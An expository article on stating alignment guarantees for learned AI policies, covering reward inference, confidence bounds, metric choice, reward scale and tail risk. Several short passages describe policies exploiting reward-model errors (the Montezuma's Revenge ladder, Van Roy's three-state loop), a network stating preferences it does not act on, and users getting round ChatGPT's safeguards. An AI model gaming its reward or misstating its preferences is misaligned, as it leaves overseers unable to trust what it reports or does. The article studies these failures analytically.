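# Alignment guarantees for learned policies: stating a metric, a confidence bound and the assumptions

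## What an alignment guarantee states

An AI system is usually called aligned when it acts as the people it serves or affects would want. An alignment guarantee makes that claim precise enough to check. It is a statement that a particular trained system performs at least at a specified level on a named metric, with at least a specified probability, if the listed assumptions hold.

A hospital might want an alignment guarantee for a robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed, an example given in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017). Before the robot goes near a patient, the hospital would like to know how far its lifting falls short of the best possible lifting, as judged by the person who taught it, and how confident to be in that estimate. If the shortfall might be too large, the robot can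 ask for more demonstrations.

### Policies, rewards and returns

Researchers usually describe such a robot and its surroundings with a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time. At each step the world is in some state (where the arm is, where the patient is), the robot takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a trained neural network. A reward function R gives each state a score, and the policy's return is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

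$$V_R^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big]$$

Here s_t is the state at step t, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

A language model fits this description too, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many training methods treat each prompt as a separate problem, so the process has a single step and return equals reward. This simplification leaves out harm that builds up over a conversation, since a chatbot can give twenty answers that each look fine and still leave its user worse off.

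The reward function that matters for alignment is the ground-truth reward, R*, which scores behaviour by how much the people concerned really value it. In a video game, the on-screen score can serve as R*, and an experimenter can hide it from the learning system and check it afterwards. No such score is available for tasks like cooking or holding a conversation.

R* may not exist. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a person's preferences must meet for a reward function to represent them. Four of the five are the classical axioms of expected utility. First, the person must be able to rank any two prospects, if only as equal. An owner who cannot weigh a broken heirloom against a week of saved evenings fails this condition. The person must also not prefer in circles, must keep the same preference between two outcomes when each is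 mixed with the same chance of a third, and must be indifferent between a middling outcome and some gamble on a better and a worse one. The fifth condition ties preferences over long histories to preferences over their parts, so that the value of a history breaks up into a discounted sum. If all five hold, a reward function exists and is unique up to a positive scale factor. If any fails, no such function exists, and there is no R* for a guarantee about return to refer to.

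### Inferring the reward from what people do and choose

Researchers cannot observe R* directly, so they infer it from evidence, mostly demonstrations or comparisons. Inferring it from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. The aim is to find a reward function that explains what an expert did, but infinitely many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration.

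Comparisons are easier for people to provide. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the environment supplies no reward signal, and a human overseer picks the better of two short stretches of behaviour. The same approach works for text, where people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public data set in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer.

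To get from choices to rewards, one needs a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′,

$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y to y′, and σ is the logistic function. If the two responses have equal reward, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, and comparison data cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale.

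Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a chatbot, builds on this model. Developers fine-tune a text-prediction network on good example answers, then collect comparisons between its responses. They use these comparisons to fit a learned reward model, a second network that stands in for R*, by choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Then they adjust the policy by reinforcement learning so that its responses score highly on the learned reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned network. The penalty is there because a policy optimized hard against the learned reward model can exploit that model's errors.

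Developers have the reward model's error on data like its training data, but this procedure gives them no figure for how well the final policy does under R*. *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* says the expected error on such data is usually low, but argues that deployment where real harm is possible still calls for "some minimal guarantees" of safety.

### The template

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, wrote down what such a guarantee should look like for a system that learns from demonstrations. In the notation used here it reads

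$$\Pr\big(g(\pi, R^*) \ge \hat{g}(\pi, D)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The data D consists of demonstrations, comparisons or both. The policy π is the one being evaluated. It need not come from D; it could be hand-written or trained for another task. The metric g takes a policy and a reward function and returns a number, such as the policy's return. The reader wants to know its value at R* but cannot compute it. The quantity ĝ can be computed because it depends only on π and D. The failure probability δ is small, often 0.05, which gives a confidence level 1−δ of 95%. The whole line then means that, with probability at least 95%, ĝ is no higher than the metric's true value.

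If lower values of the metric are better, the inequality reverses and the guarantee gives an upper bound. The usual example is policy loss, which is the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the learned policy, both under R*.

Pr causes the most trouble because the formula doesn't show what is random. One possibility is to treat the data as random and R* as fixed but unknown. The demonstrator might have produced a different set of demonstrations on another day, and the procedure gives a true bound for at least 95% of the sets that might have come up. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, take this reading and state explicitly that D is the random variable. The other possibility is to hold the data fixed and treat the reward function as uncertain. Brown and colleagues compute ĝ this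 way. They draw many reward functions that are plausible given the data, evaluate the policy under each, and report the value that only a fraction δ of the results fall below. Both kinds of statement can be labelled "95%" but they mean different things, so a guarantee should specify which one it is.

The formula also leaves out the assumptions. With A as the set of assumptions, the template becomes "if A holds, then Pr(…) ≥ 1−δ". The failure probability δ covers bad luck when A holds, but not the chance that A is false. If δ is 5% and a reader thinks A has an 80% chance of being true, the guarantee only assures that reader of a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%.

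### A specimen, taken apart

Here is a full statement, with invented numbers, for a robot that puts dishes away. Its form follows *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022), which uses the same household task as an illustration.

> Given the 40 demonstrations that the kitchen's owner gave in May, the probability is at least 95% that version 3 of the dish-stowing policy has a normalised loss of at most 10% under the owner's reward function R*. Normalised loss is the gap in return between the best policy and this one, divided by the gap between the best policy and a robot that acts at random. This guarantee assumes that R* exists, does not change, and is a weighted sum of twelve listed features, such as breakages, time taken and plates on the right shelf. It assumes that all weightings were equally plausible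 before the demonstrations, and that the owner chooses better actions more often than worse ones, by a stated formula. It also assumes that dishes behave in the real kitchen as they do in the simulator, and that the messes the robot will meet come from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

Without the metric, the guarantee says only that the robot is aligned with its owner with 95% probability, and the reader can't tell what "aligned" rules out. A bare number, such as "loss at most 4", would hardly help, since rewards have no natural unit and anyone can turn a loss of 4 into a loss of 0.04 by rescaling. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and a random one, which turns the threshold into a percentage that a user can set. Even this metric doesn't show how the loss is spread across evenings. If the best policy earns 100 each evening and a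 random one earns 0, a robot with a 10% loss might earn 90 every evening, or it might earn 100 on nineteen evenings and −100 on the twentieth, when it drops the china. Both average 90, but the owner may well care which it is, and would need a different metric to find out.

Without the probability, the sentence becomes "the policy's loss is at most 10%". Read literally, this is a claim of certainty, which 40 demonstrations cannot support. More likely the writer has reported a best estimate, which can be badly wrong. In the Atari game Beam Rider, with the score hidden from the learner, Brown and colleagues compared four policies of increasing skill with one that did nothing and stayed alive until the emulator timed out. Averaged over the plausible reward functions, the do-nothing policy ranked first, with a predicted return of 102.5 against 57.6 for the best of the other four. The 95% lower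 bounds reversed that order, at −1,557 for the do-nothing policy and 31.5 for the best of the others. The actual game scores gave the same ranking as the bounds, with zero for the do-nothing policy and about 2,587 for the other.

Of the parts of a guarantee, the assumptions are the easiest to omit without the statement looking incomplete. "With 95% probability, normalised loss is at most 10%" still seems complete, but the reader can't tell whether it applies to a kitchen with a toddler in it, or what to check before relying on it. The reader also can't tell how much of the 95% came from the demonstrations and how much from the formula for how the owner chooses. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites two results about such formulas. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that in general one cannot infer both a person's reward function and how that person acts on it from behaviour alone, so somebody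 has to assume how the person acts or learn it from other data. Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong assumption about this almost always produces a wrong reward function. Suppose the owner nearly always leaves the pans to soak overnight, out of tiredness, but would much rather find them clean. Under the stated formula, every further demonstration would tighten the bound while making the robot more confident in the false conclusion that the owner values soaking.

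A statement about a chatbot has the same parts. Chittepu and colleagues bound the average harmfulness of a model's responses. For at least a fraction 1−δ of possible data sets, their procedure does not return a model whose average harm exceeds a user-set tolerance τ, because each candidate must first pass a statistical test on held-out data. The harm scores come from a learned cost model, a network trained on human judgements of which response is more harmful, so the guarantee applies to that network's scores. To extend it to harm as people see it, one has to add to the assumptions A that the network is right, at least on average, about the responses this particular model produces, which is a large assumption and easy to miss.

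### Results that resemble a guarantee

Most evidence about AI systems comes as a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test questions that a system answers correctly. A score alone has no confidence bound. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on those questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, warns that evaluators often report one figure without making clear which they mean. The uncertainty differs because an estimate for the population has to account for chance in which questions were included in the test, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the population.

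A test record can become a guarantee only if it is stated with a confidence bound and assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, which might suggest that it probably fails less than once per million miles. At 95% confidence, however, the record supports only a ceiling of about three failures per million miles, because a car that averages one would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing. The ceiling also holds only while road conditions stay the same. Human drivers might grow more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, a possibility raised in the paper. Red-teaming, where testers look for failures, is harder to convert into a guarantee because a search that finds no failures has no obvious δ. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT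 for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day.

Convergence theorems describe how training progresses but don't give a number for the particular policy a developer has. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) proves that the distance between the best attainable value of its objective and the value its algorithm attains shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of training rounds, down to a small approximation error. The notation for such rates omits the constant factor, so a developer who stops at T = 10,000 knows that another 10,000 rounds would roughly halve the part of the bound that is still shrinking, but not whether the distance is now 0.01 or 50. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, treats convergence of the final policy as grounds for calling it "a strategically aligned solution", which seems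 too generous. The duality gap, which the survey also describes, is closer to a guarantee. It measures how far a given policy is from an equilibrium of the game that people's preferences define. An upper bound on that gap would be a number about one policy, but someone would still have to compute it from a finite set of preferences and attach a failure probability δ.

A theorem can also include a δ without bounding the error of any particular trained model. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a system that draws several candidate responses and learns to pick a good one. They prove exactly when some finite amount of data is enough to make its error rate at most ε with probability 1−δ. The condition depends on how rich the class of possible reward functions is. A developer can use it to determine whether the task is learnable,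 but it doesn't measure any trained model. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, define a "probably approximately aligned" policy as one that comes within ε of the best achievable social welfare with probability at least 1−δ. They prove that such policies exist if the planner's model of the world is accurate enough. The theorem is sound, but the accuracy it assumes can be very high. If people's welfare varies over a range of 1 per step, the discount factor is γ = 0.9, and a shortfall of 10% of the total range is acceptable, then the model's error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, must stay below about one part in eight million for every state and action. A model that gave 50.03% to an event whose true chance is 50% would exceed that limit.

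A formal proof about a modelled system has no sampling error, so it has no statistical δ. Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI guarantees to be proofs where possible, showing that the system meets a written safety specification relative to a mathematical model of the world. Where no proof is available, they would accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, which is close to the template. Both forms depend on assumptions. The best-documented example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that covers its C code and, on some processors, its binary. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be correct for the proof to hold: about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works as its model predicts, and no other device overwriting the kernel's memory. The developers regard the list as a strength,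 because someone who wants to trust the system can check a few specific things instead of many thousands of lines of code. A proof about a kitchen robot would need a similar list that included the model of the kitchen.

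## Choosing what to measure

The choice of metric comes before the statistics, because a guarantee with a correct bound can still fail to protect the person who relies on it if the metric is wrong. The kitchen robot's guarantee limited its normalised loss to 10%, and a robot that dropped the china every twentieth evening could meet that limit.

### Six candidates

In the formulas below, $V_R^{\pi}$ is the return of policy π under reward function R, $V_R^{*}$ is the return of the best possible policy, and $\pi_b$ is a baseline policy, such as the system now in use. C is a cost function that scores harm, and τ is the tolerance, the most harm the user will accept.

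| Metric | Formula | What a guarantee provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return | $V_{R^*}^{\pi}$ | a lower bound |
| Policy loss | $V_{R^*}^{*}-V_{R^*}^{\pi}$ | an upper bound |
| Improvement over a baseline | $V_{R^*}^{\pi}-V_{R^*}^{\pi_b}$ | a lower bound |
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]$ | an upper bound of τ |
| Probability of a harmful event | $\Pr_{\pi}(\text{harm})$ | an upper bound |
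| Loss in every state | $\max_s\,[V_{R^*}^{*}(s)-V_{R^*}^{\pi}(s)]$ | an upper bound of ε |

Return is the most direct of these metrics but the hardest to interpret. For example, the lower bound of 31.5 for the best Beam Rider player was informative only when compared with the bounds for other players.

A policy loss of 0 means that no policy could do better, and adding a constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged. But computing the loss requires knowing the best possible return, which is feasible for a small simulated kitchen and not for a language model. A policy with zero loss can also be unsafe. If one in ten patients dies even under the best policy for a surgical robot, as many may die under a policy with zero loss.

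Improvement over a baseline suits most buyers, who are deciding whether to replace what they have. It can be measured without knowing the best possible return. However, beating a bad baseline is little evidence that a policy is good.

Expected cost measures harm separately from usefulness. If a single return combines the two, a robot that stows dishes fast enough can make up for the plates it breaks. A separate limit on expected cost prevents speed from offsetting breakage. For language models, the costs usually come from a learned cost model. An average cost of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 could mean slight harm in every response, or maximum harm in one response in a hundred and none in the rest. If costs are never negative, a limit of τ on the average also limits severe harm, because the probability that the cost reaches a positive value c is at most τ/c. A cost model fitted to comparisons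 has no natural zero, so its scores may be negative, in which case this bound no longer follows.

The probability of a harmful event requires no reward scale, and most readers understand it. It does require a definition of the event that two assessors would apply in the same way, and it counts every such event equally. It also needs a stated unit, such as per response or per day. At a rate of one harmful response per million, a chatbot that gives 100 million responses a day would produce about a hundred harmful ones daily, but ordinary testing could not easily measure a per-response rate that low.

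### Loss in every state, and a short test for it

An average over starting situations can hide a bad one. If one evening in a thousand begins with a toddler in the kitchen, an average loss of 0.1 leaves room for a loss of 100 on those evenings. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call a policy ε-value aligned only if its loss is small wherever it starts:

$$V_{R^*}^{*}(s)-V_{R^*}^{\pi}(s)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state } s$$

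A policy that meets this condition still meets it if toddlers become more common. However, a single bad state makes a policy fail the condition, even if the robot will never reach that state. For a language model, the states include every prompt that anyone could type.

Checking the states one by one is rarely practical, so Brown and colleagues look for a short set of questions that can test any robot. They require the test to pass a misaligned policy with probability at most δ_fpr and to fail an aligned one with probability at most δ_fnr. The bound δ_fpr corresponds to the failure probability δ of a guarantee, since it limits the chance of accepting an unacceptable policy.

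The simplest case is a test for exact alignment, with ε = 0. Suppose the tester's reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), and the robot is "rational", meaning it always picks actions that maximise some reward w′·φ(s) built from the same features. In each state, let a be a best action under the tester's reward and b a worse one. Let Φ_a and Φ_b be the discounted feature totals from taking each action and then following the tester's best policy. Then w·(Φ_a − Φ_b) > 0. If the robot's weights w′ satisfy the same inequality for every such pair of actions, every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the tester. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the test consists only of those that remain.

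In one small gridworld, the tester's reward is 50 for reaching a green square, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue (water) square. Two questions are enough to verify the robot's alignment: whether it would rather go to the green square than wander over more white ones, and whether it would rather cross white squares than blue ones. In a simulated driving task, where the tester's reward was known only through preferences between trajectories, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

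Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can verify ε-value alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward function. The tester must be able to build any test environment on those states and see the robot's entire policy in it.

Rationality is the most important assumption here, because it lets us infer behaviour everywhere from a few answers. A trained network need not maximise any simple reward, and it might answer questions about its preferences one way and act another. Observing its actions instead doesn't allow exact verification, because a policy that chose well in a state once may choose differently the next time.

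### The scale of R*

Multiply R* by a positive number c, and every return multiplies by c, so the loss does too:

$$V_{cR^*}^{*}-V_{cR^*}^{\pi}=c\,\big(V_{R^*}^{*}-V_{R^*}^{\pi}\big)$$

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) point out in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that multiplying R* by a positive constant c doesn't change the preferences it represents, so for any fixed ε above zero, a small enough c makes any policy "ε-optimal". They distinguish tasks where the environment gives an actual reward, such as money, from tasks where the reward function is a mathematical device for representing preferences. If the reward is in dollars, a loss of 4 means four dollars. If the reward function only represents preferences, "loss at most 4" means nothing until somebody fixes the scale.

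Lazzati and colleagues show that no useful measure of the gap between two returns can ignore both scale and shift. Dividing one return by the other removes the scale but not the shift, while subtracting removes the shift but not the scale. Rescaling and shifting together can turn any pair of unequal returns into any other pair in the same order. For example, subtracting 4 from returns of 10 and 4 and then dividing by 6 gives 1 and 0. A measure that ignored both operations would have to give all such pairs the same value. Two returns alone therefore establish which policy is better, but expressing how much better requires a third number or an agreed unit.

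One common remedy is to normalise the weights. If each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute weights sum to 1, every reward lies between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99, returns then lie between −100 and 100, and no loss can exceed 200. This fixes the scale but can make a large loss look small. If every possible policy in a particular kitchen has a return between 40 and 42, a loss of 2 is the worst possible there, yet it is only 1% of the 200-point range. The scale also depends on which features are chosen and how they are measured.

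The kitchen robot's normalised loss avoids this problem, because its reference policy, a robot that acts at random, supplies the third number:

$$\frac{V_{R^*}^{*}-V_{R^*}^{\pi}}{V_{R^*}^{*}-V_{R^*}^{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Rescaling or shifting the rewards doesn't change the normalized loss, but the choice of reference policy can change it a lot. Suppose the best policy earns 100, a random one earns 0, and the worst possible one earns −900. A policy that earns 50 has a loss of 50% measured against the random policy and 5% measured against the worst. Both figures are correct, so a guarantee has to specify its reference. The claim that a policy is at least as good as the baseline needs no scale, because it depends only on how the two policies rank.

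The third remedy is to express the loss in a unit that people recognise. If R* counts one broken plate as −1, a loss of 4 is as bad as four broken plates, and the owner can judge whether that is tolerable. The Bradley–Terry model gives comparison data a unit of their own by tying reward differences to how often people choose the better response. This unit depends partly on how consistent the annotators are, so more careful annotators would produce larger reward differences for the same responses and a larger loss for the same policy.

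### Averages and tails

Suppose policy A always returns 0.9, while policy B returns 1 with probability 0.999 and −99 otherwise. Both have an average return of 0.9, since B's average is 0.999 − 0.099. The table assumes that the best possible policy always returns 1.

| Metric | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average return | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Policy loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a negative return | 0 | 0.1% |
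| Value at risk (VaR), 5% level | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs | 0.9 | −1 |
| Worst return | 0.9 | −99 |

Return and loss cannot distinguish the two policies. Value at risk, here the return at the fifth percentile, ranks B above A because the disaster occurs in fewer than one run in twenty. Conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst 5% of runs, does reflect the disaster. It occurs in one in fifty of those runs, so the average is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1. The choice of tail measure therefore matters. A quantile does not show how bad the outcomes beyond it are, and its level, α, must be smaller than the probability of the feared event. α relates to randomness in the policy's runs and is separate from δ, the chance that the guarantee itself is wrong.

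Defenders of the average can reasonably reply that, if R* is correct, the −99 already includes everything that makes the disaster terrible, so adding a tail measure would count the disaster twice. Someone whose preferences R* represents is indifferent between A and B, by the definition of expected utility. If the owner prefers A, then −99 is the wrong number. If the owner would accept B only once the chance of disaster fell to one in 100,000, the correct value is about −10,000, and the average then favours A by a wide margin at the original odds.

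The reply works in principle, but it depends entirely on estimating one extreme value correctly, and the usual data are poor for that. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer a normal outcome worth 1 to a disaster worth −9 about 99.995% of the time, and to one worth −99 practically always. A thousand comparisons would almost certainly come out the same in both cases. To tell −9 from −99, researchers have to ask people about gambles, or about what they would give up to avoid a small risk. Researchers also often confine rewards to a fixed interval, as Lazzati and colleagues do with −1 to 1. If everyday differences fill most of that interval, it can't also represent an outcome a thousand times worse.

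Another difficulty arises when many copies of a policy run at once. R* for one household can correctly value the loss of one set of dishes, but it doesn't determine whether a million households losing theirs on the same day, because they all use the same neural network, is a million times as bad or worse.

The average is the right metric when episodes are separate and recoverable and people have deliberately set the penalties for bad outcomes. When harm is irreversible, or the reward was learned from everyday comparisons, a guarantee should also bound the probability of the specified disaster. The case for this bound is stronger when the average is estimated from tests, because a hundred runs of B have a 90% chance of containing no disaster, and B's sample average is then 1, better than A's.

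### Why a reward model's accuracy is no substitute

Developers often evaluate a learned reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as people do. Accuracy is easy to measure, but it describes the reward model, not the return of the policy trained on it. An accuracy of 95% therefore does not make it nearly certain that the resulting chatbot will do well.

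Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show how far apart the two can be. They study reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model r spreads its scores over the responses that a policy is likely to give to a prompt x:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, training changes the policy very slowly, even if the scores rank them perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the score variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise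 the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with a model that ranks almost every pair wrong can raise it fast if that model scores one good response far above the rest.

The researchers then tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as R*. One learned reward model had a variance of 0.630 and ranked only 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Another was perfectly accurate because they made it by compressing the true reward's scores, which reduced the variance to 0.111. The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate one. Across the handful of models in the experiment, the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. A combined measure of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation,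 at 0.94.

Accuracy is still useful. With longer training, a policy can exploit an inaccurate reward model's errors until the policy's true reward falls, and accurate models are usually less prone to this. In best-of-N sampling, where a system draws several responses and returns the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate model is always optimal. But none of these results lets us derive a bound on return from a model's accuracy.

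Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test set, and training moves the policy towards responses that may be rare there. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so a model that is right on 999 pairs and wrong on the one that involves a disaster scores 99.9%. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example of how much damage one error can do. The agent waits in a common state worth 0, passes through an intermediate state worth −1, and reaches a goal worth M before returning to the start. If M = 20 and the wait lasts about 100 steps, this loop earns roughly 0.2 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except in the intermediate state, where it is 1 instead of −1, perhaps because people like to see the agent getting close. The best policy under the learned reward is then to stay in that state forever and collect 1 per step. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest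 possible. Something similar happened in experiments with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a policy trained on human preferences climbed a ladder towards a key and stalled on the top rung.

### Distances between reward functions that do bound return

The ordinary distance between two lists of reward values is not a suitable alternative to accuracy for comparing a learned reward R̂ with R*, though another measure might be. For example, R* and 1000R* rank all policies identically despite being far apart. The distance between 0.001R* and −0.001R* is small, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

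Lazzati and colleagues discuss a distance that does bound return, the largest difference that any policy's return can show between the two reward functions:

$$d^{\mathrm{all}}(\hat R,R^*)=\sup_{\pi}\big|V_{\hat R}^{\pi}-V_{R^*}^{\pi}\big|$$

If this distance is at most ε, the return computed under R̂ is within ε of the true return for every policy. The true return of the policy that is best under R̂ is then at most 2ε below the highest possible true return, because the computed return can be up to ε too low for the truly best policy and up to ε too high for the policy that is best under R̂.

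Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a small value of this distance from demonstrations alone, even when given the exact environment and expert policy. In their example, a diner values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad vegetable soup at −1, and so always picks the muffin. Suppose the learned reward is 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup. It fits the diner's behaviour closely, since the muffin is within 0.01 of the best option, but a robot that maximises it serves soup, with a true loss of 2. The demonstrations contain no information about the options the diner never chose, so reducing the distance requires other evidence, such as comparisons.

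This distance also inherits the scale problem, since doubling R* changes it. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove the scale before measuring. They first strip out differences that cannot affect the order of policies. One such difference is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. These terms cancel along any path except for the value at the start, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. They then divide each reward function by its size and measure the distance d between the results. For any two policies such that R̂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

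$$V_{R^*}^{\pi_1}-V_{R^*}^{\pi_2}\le U\cdot\Big(\max_{\pi}V_{R^*}^{\pi}-\min_{\pi}V_{R^*}^{\pi}\Big)\cdot d(\hat R,R^*)$$

where U is a constant for the given environment and choice of distance. This suits a baseline comparison. Let π₁ be the current system and π₂ a new one that scores at least as well under R̂. The inequality limits how far the new system can fall below the old one under R*, as a share of the whole range of returns. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some pair of policies really would go badly wrong. On one version of the scale, which runs from 0 to 1, nearly all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), so 0.5 indicates no useful relation.

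Using the inequality in a guarantee requires a value for U and an upper bound on the distance to R*, which nobody observes. This distance is hard to estimate even when R* is available. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two reward functions whose true distance was 0, probably because sampling noise adds up. The estimates still ranked the test rewards correctly, which is enough for comparing reward models but not for a tight bound.

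### Whether R* exists when people disagree

All these metrics assume an R*, except a directly defined probability of harm or a cost that people can observe, but even one person's preferences may not have an R*. For example, an owner might want the fastest robot whose chance of breaking anything is at most 1%. Suppose one policy is fast but breaks things too often, and another stays within the limit but is slow. A robot that chooses at random between them each evening might just meet the limit, and the owner would rank this mixture above both policies. No reward function can do so, because the mixture's return is a weighted average of the two policies' returns. The owner's ranking therefore violates the expected-utility conditions that Bowling and colleagues set out. A usefulness metric with a separate limit on the probability of harm describes what this owner wants accurately, which a single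 return cannot do.

With many people there may be an R* for each of them and none for the group. Berdoz and Wattenhofer give the most explicit answer, for an AI system that makes decisions for a society. Each person i has a utility u_i(s) for each state of society, between fixed limits. A social welfare function W then combines the N utilities into one number. They require that the resulting ranking works for any set of utilities, that it puts s above s′ whenever everyone does, that other options don't affect how it ranks two states, and that everyone counts equally. With some technical conditions, this leaves the power means:

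$$W_q(u(s))=\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i(s)^q\Big)^{1/q}$$

With q = 1 this is the average. As q approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as q goes to −∞ it becomes the welfare of the worst-off person. The values of q one can use depend on what one can meaningfully compare between people.

| What the utilities allow one to compare | Welfare functions available |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing between people | none, by Arrow's impossibility theorem |
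| Gains and losses between people | the sum or average |
| Who is better off than whom | the minimum or maximum |
| Both of these | the sum, minimum or maximum |
| Ratios, such as "twice as satisfied" | any power mean |

The choice of metric affects which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy leaves two people with utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and another leaves both with 0.5. The first policy has the higher average, at 0.55 against 0.50, but the second has the higher minimum and the higher geometric mean.

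Once somebody has chosen W, the alignment metric is the expected discounted welfare from state s onward:

$$\mathcal{W}^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,W_q\big(u(s_{t+1})\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

This is an ordinary return whose reward is the expected welfare of the next state. So a group has an R* on this account, but only relative to a choice of W, and only if its members and their preferences stay the same over time. In this notation, a "probably approximately aligned" (δ-ε-PAA) policy is one for which, in any given state s,

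$$\mathcal{W}^{\pi}(s)\ge\max_{\pi'}\mathcal{W}^{\pi'}(s)-\varepsilon\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta$$

The existence proof by Berdoz and Wattenhofer covers any finite q and requires the planner's world model p̂ to be this close to the true dynamics p:

$$\sup_{s,a}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)<\frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}{8\,\Delta\mathcal{W}^2}$$

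Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the model's error, and Δ𝒲 is the difference between the highest and lowest possible discounted welfare. The proof constructs the policy using a planner that simulates possible futures with p̂, collects ratings of the simulated states from a random sample of people, and picks the action with the highest estimated welfare. The probability δ accounts for random error in the simulations and in the sample of people.

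The condition is severe. The earlier limit of one part in eight million was for γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, which gives more weight to the distant future, the same tolerance requires one part in eighty billion. With γ = 0.9, two possible actions, δ = 5% and a perfect world model, the proof's formulas also require more than 700 million simulated outcomes per estimate and ratings from over 99% of the population in a country of ten million. A better proof might need far less data. There is no comparable result for the worst-off person's welfare, because a sample may miss that person.

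Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that such policies are out of reach in most realistic settings and propose a weaker standard. A policy is δ-ω-safe if, with probability at least 1−δ, every action it might take leads to states from which the best policy could still achieve an expected welfare of at least ω. Any existing system can be made to meet this standard by blocking actions that don't clearly pass, although with a poor world model this may block every action. The standard protects against irreversible mistakes but doesn't ensure that welfare ever reaches ω, because the system may never follow the good policy that it keeps available.

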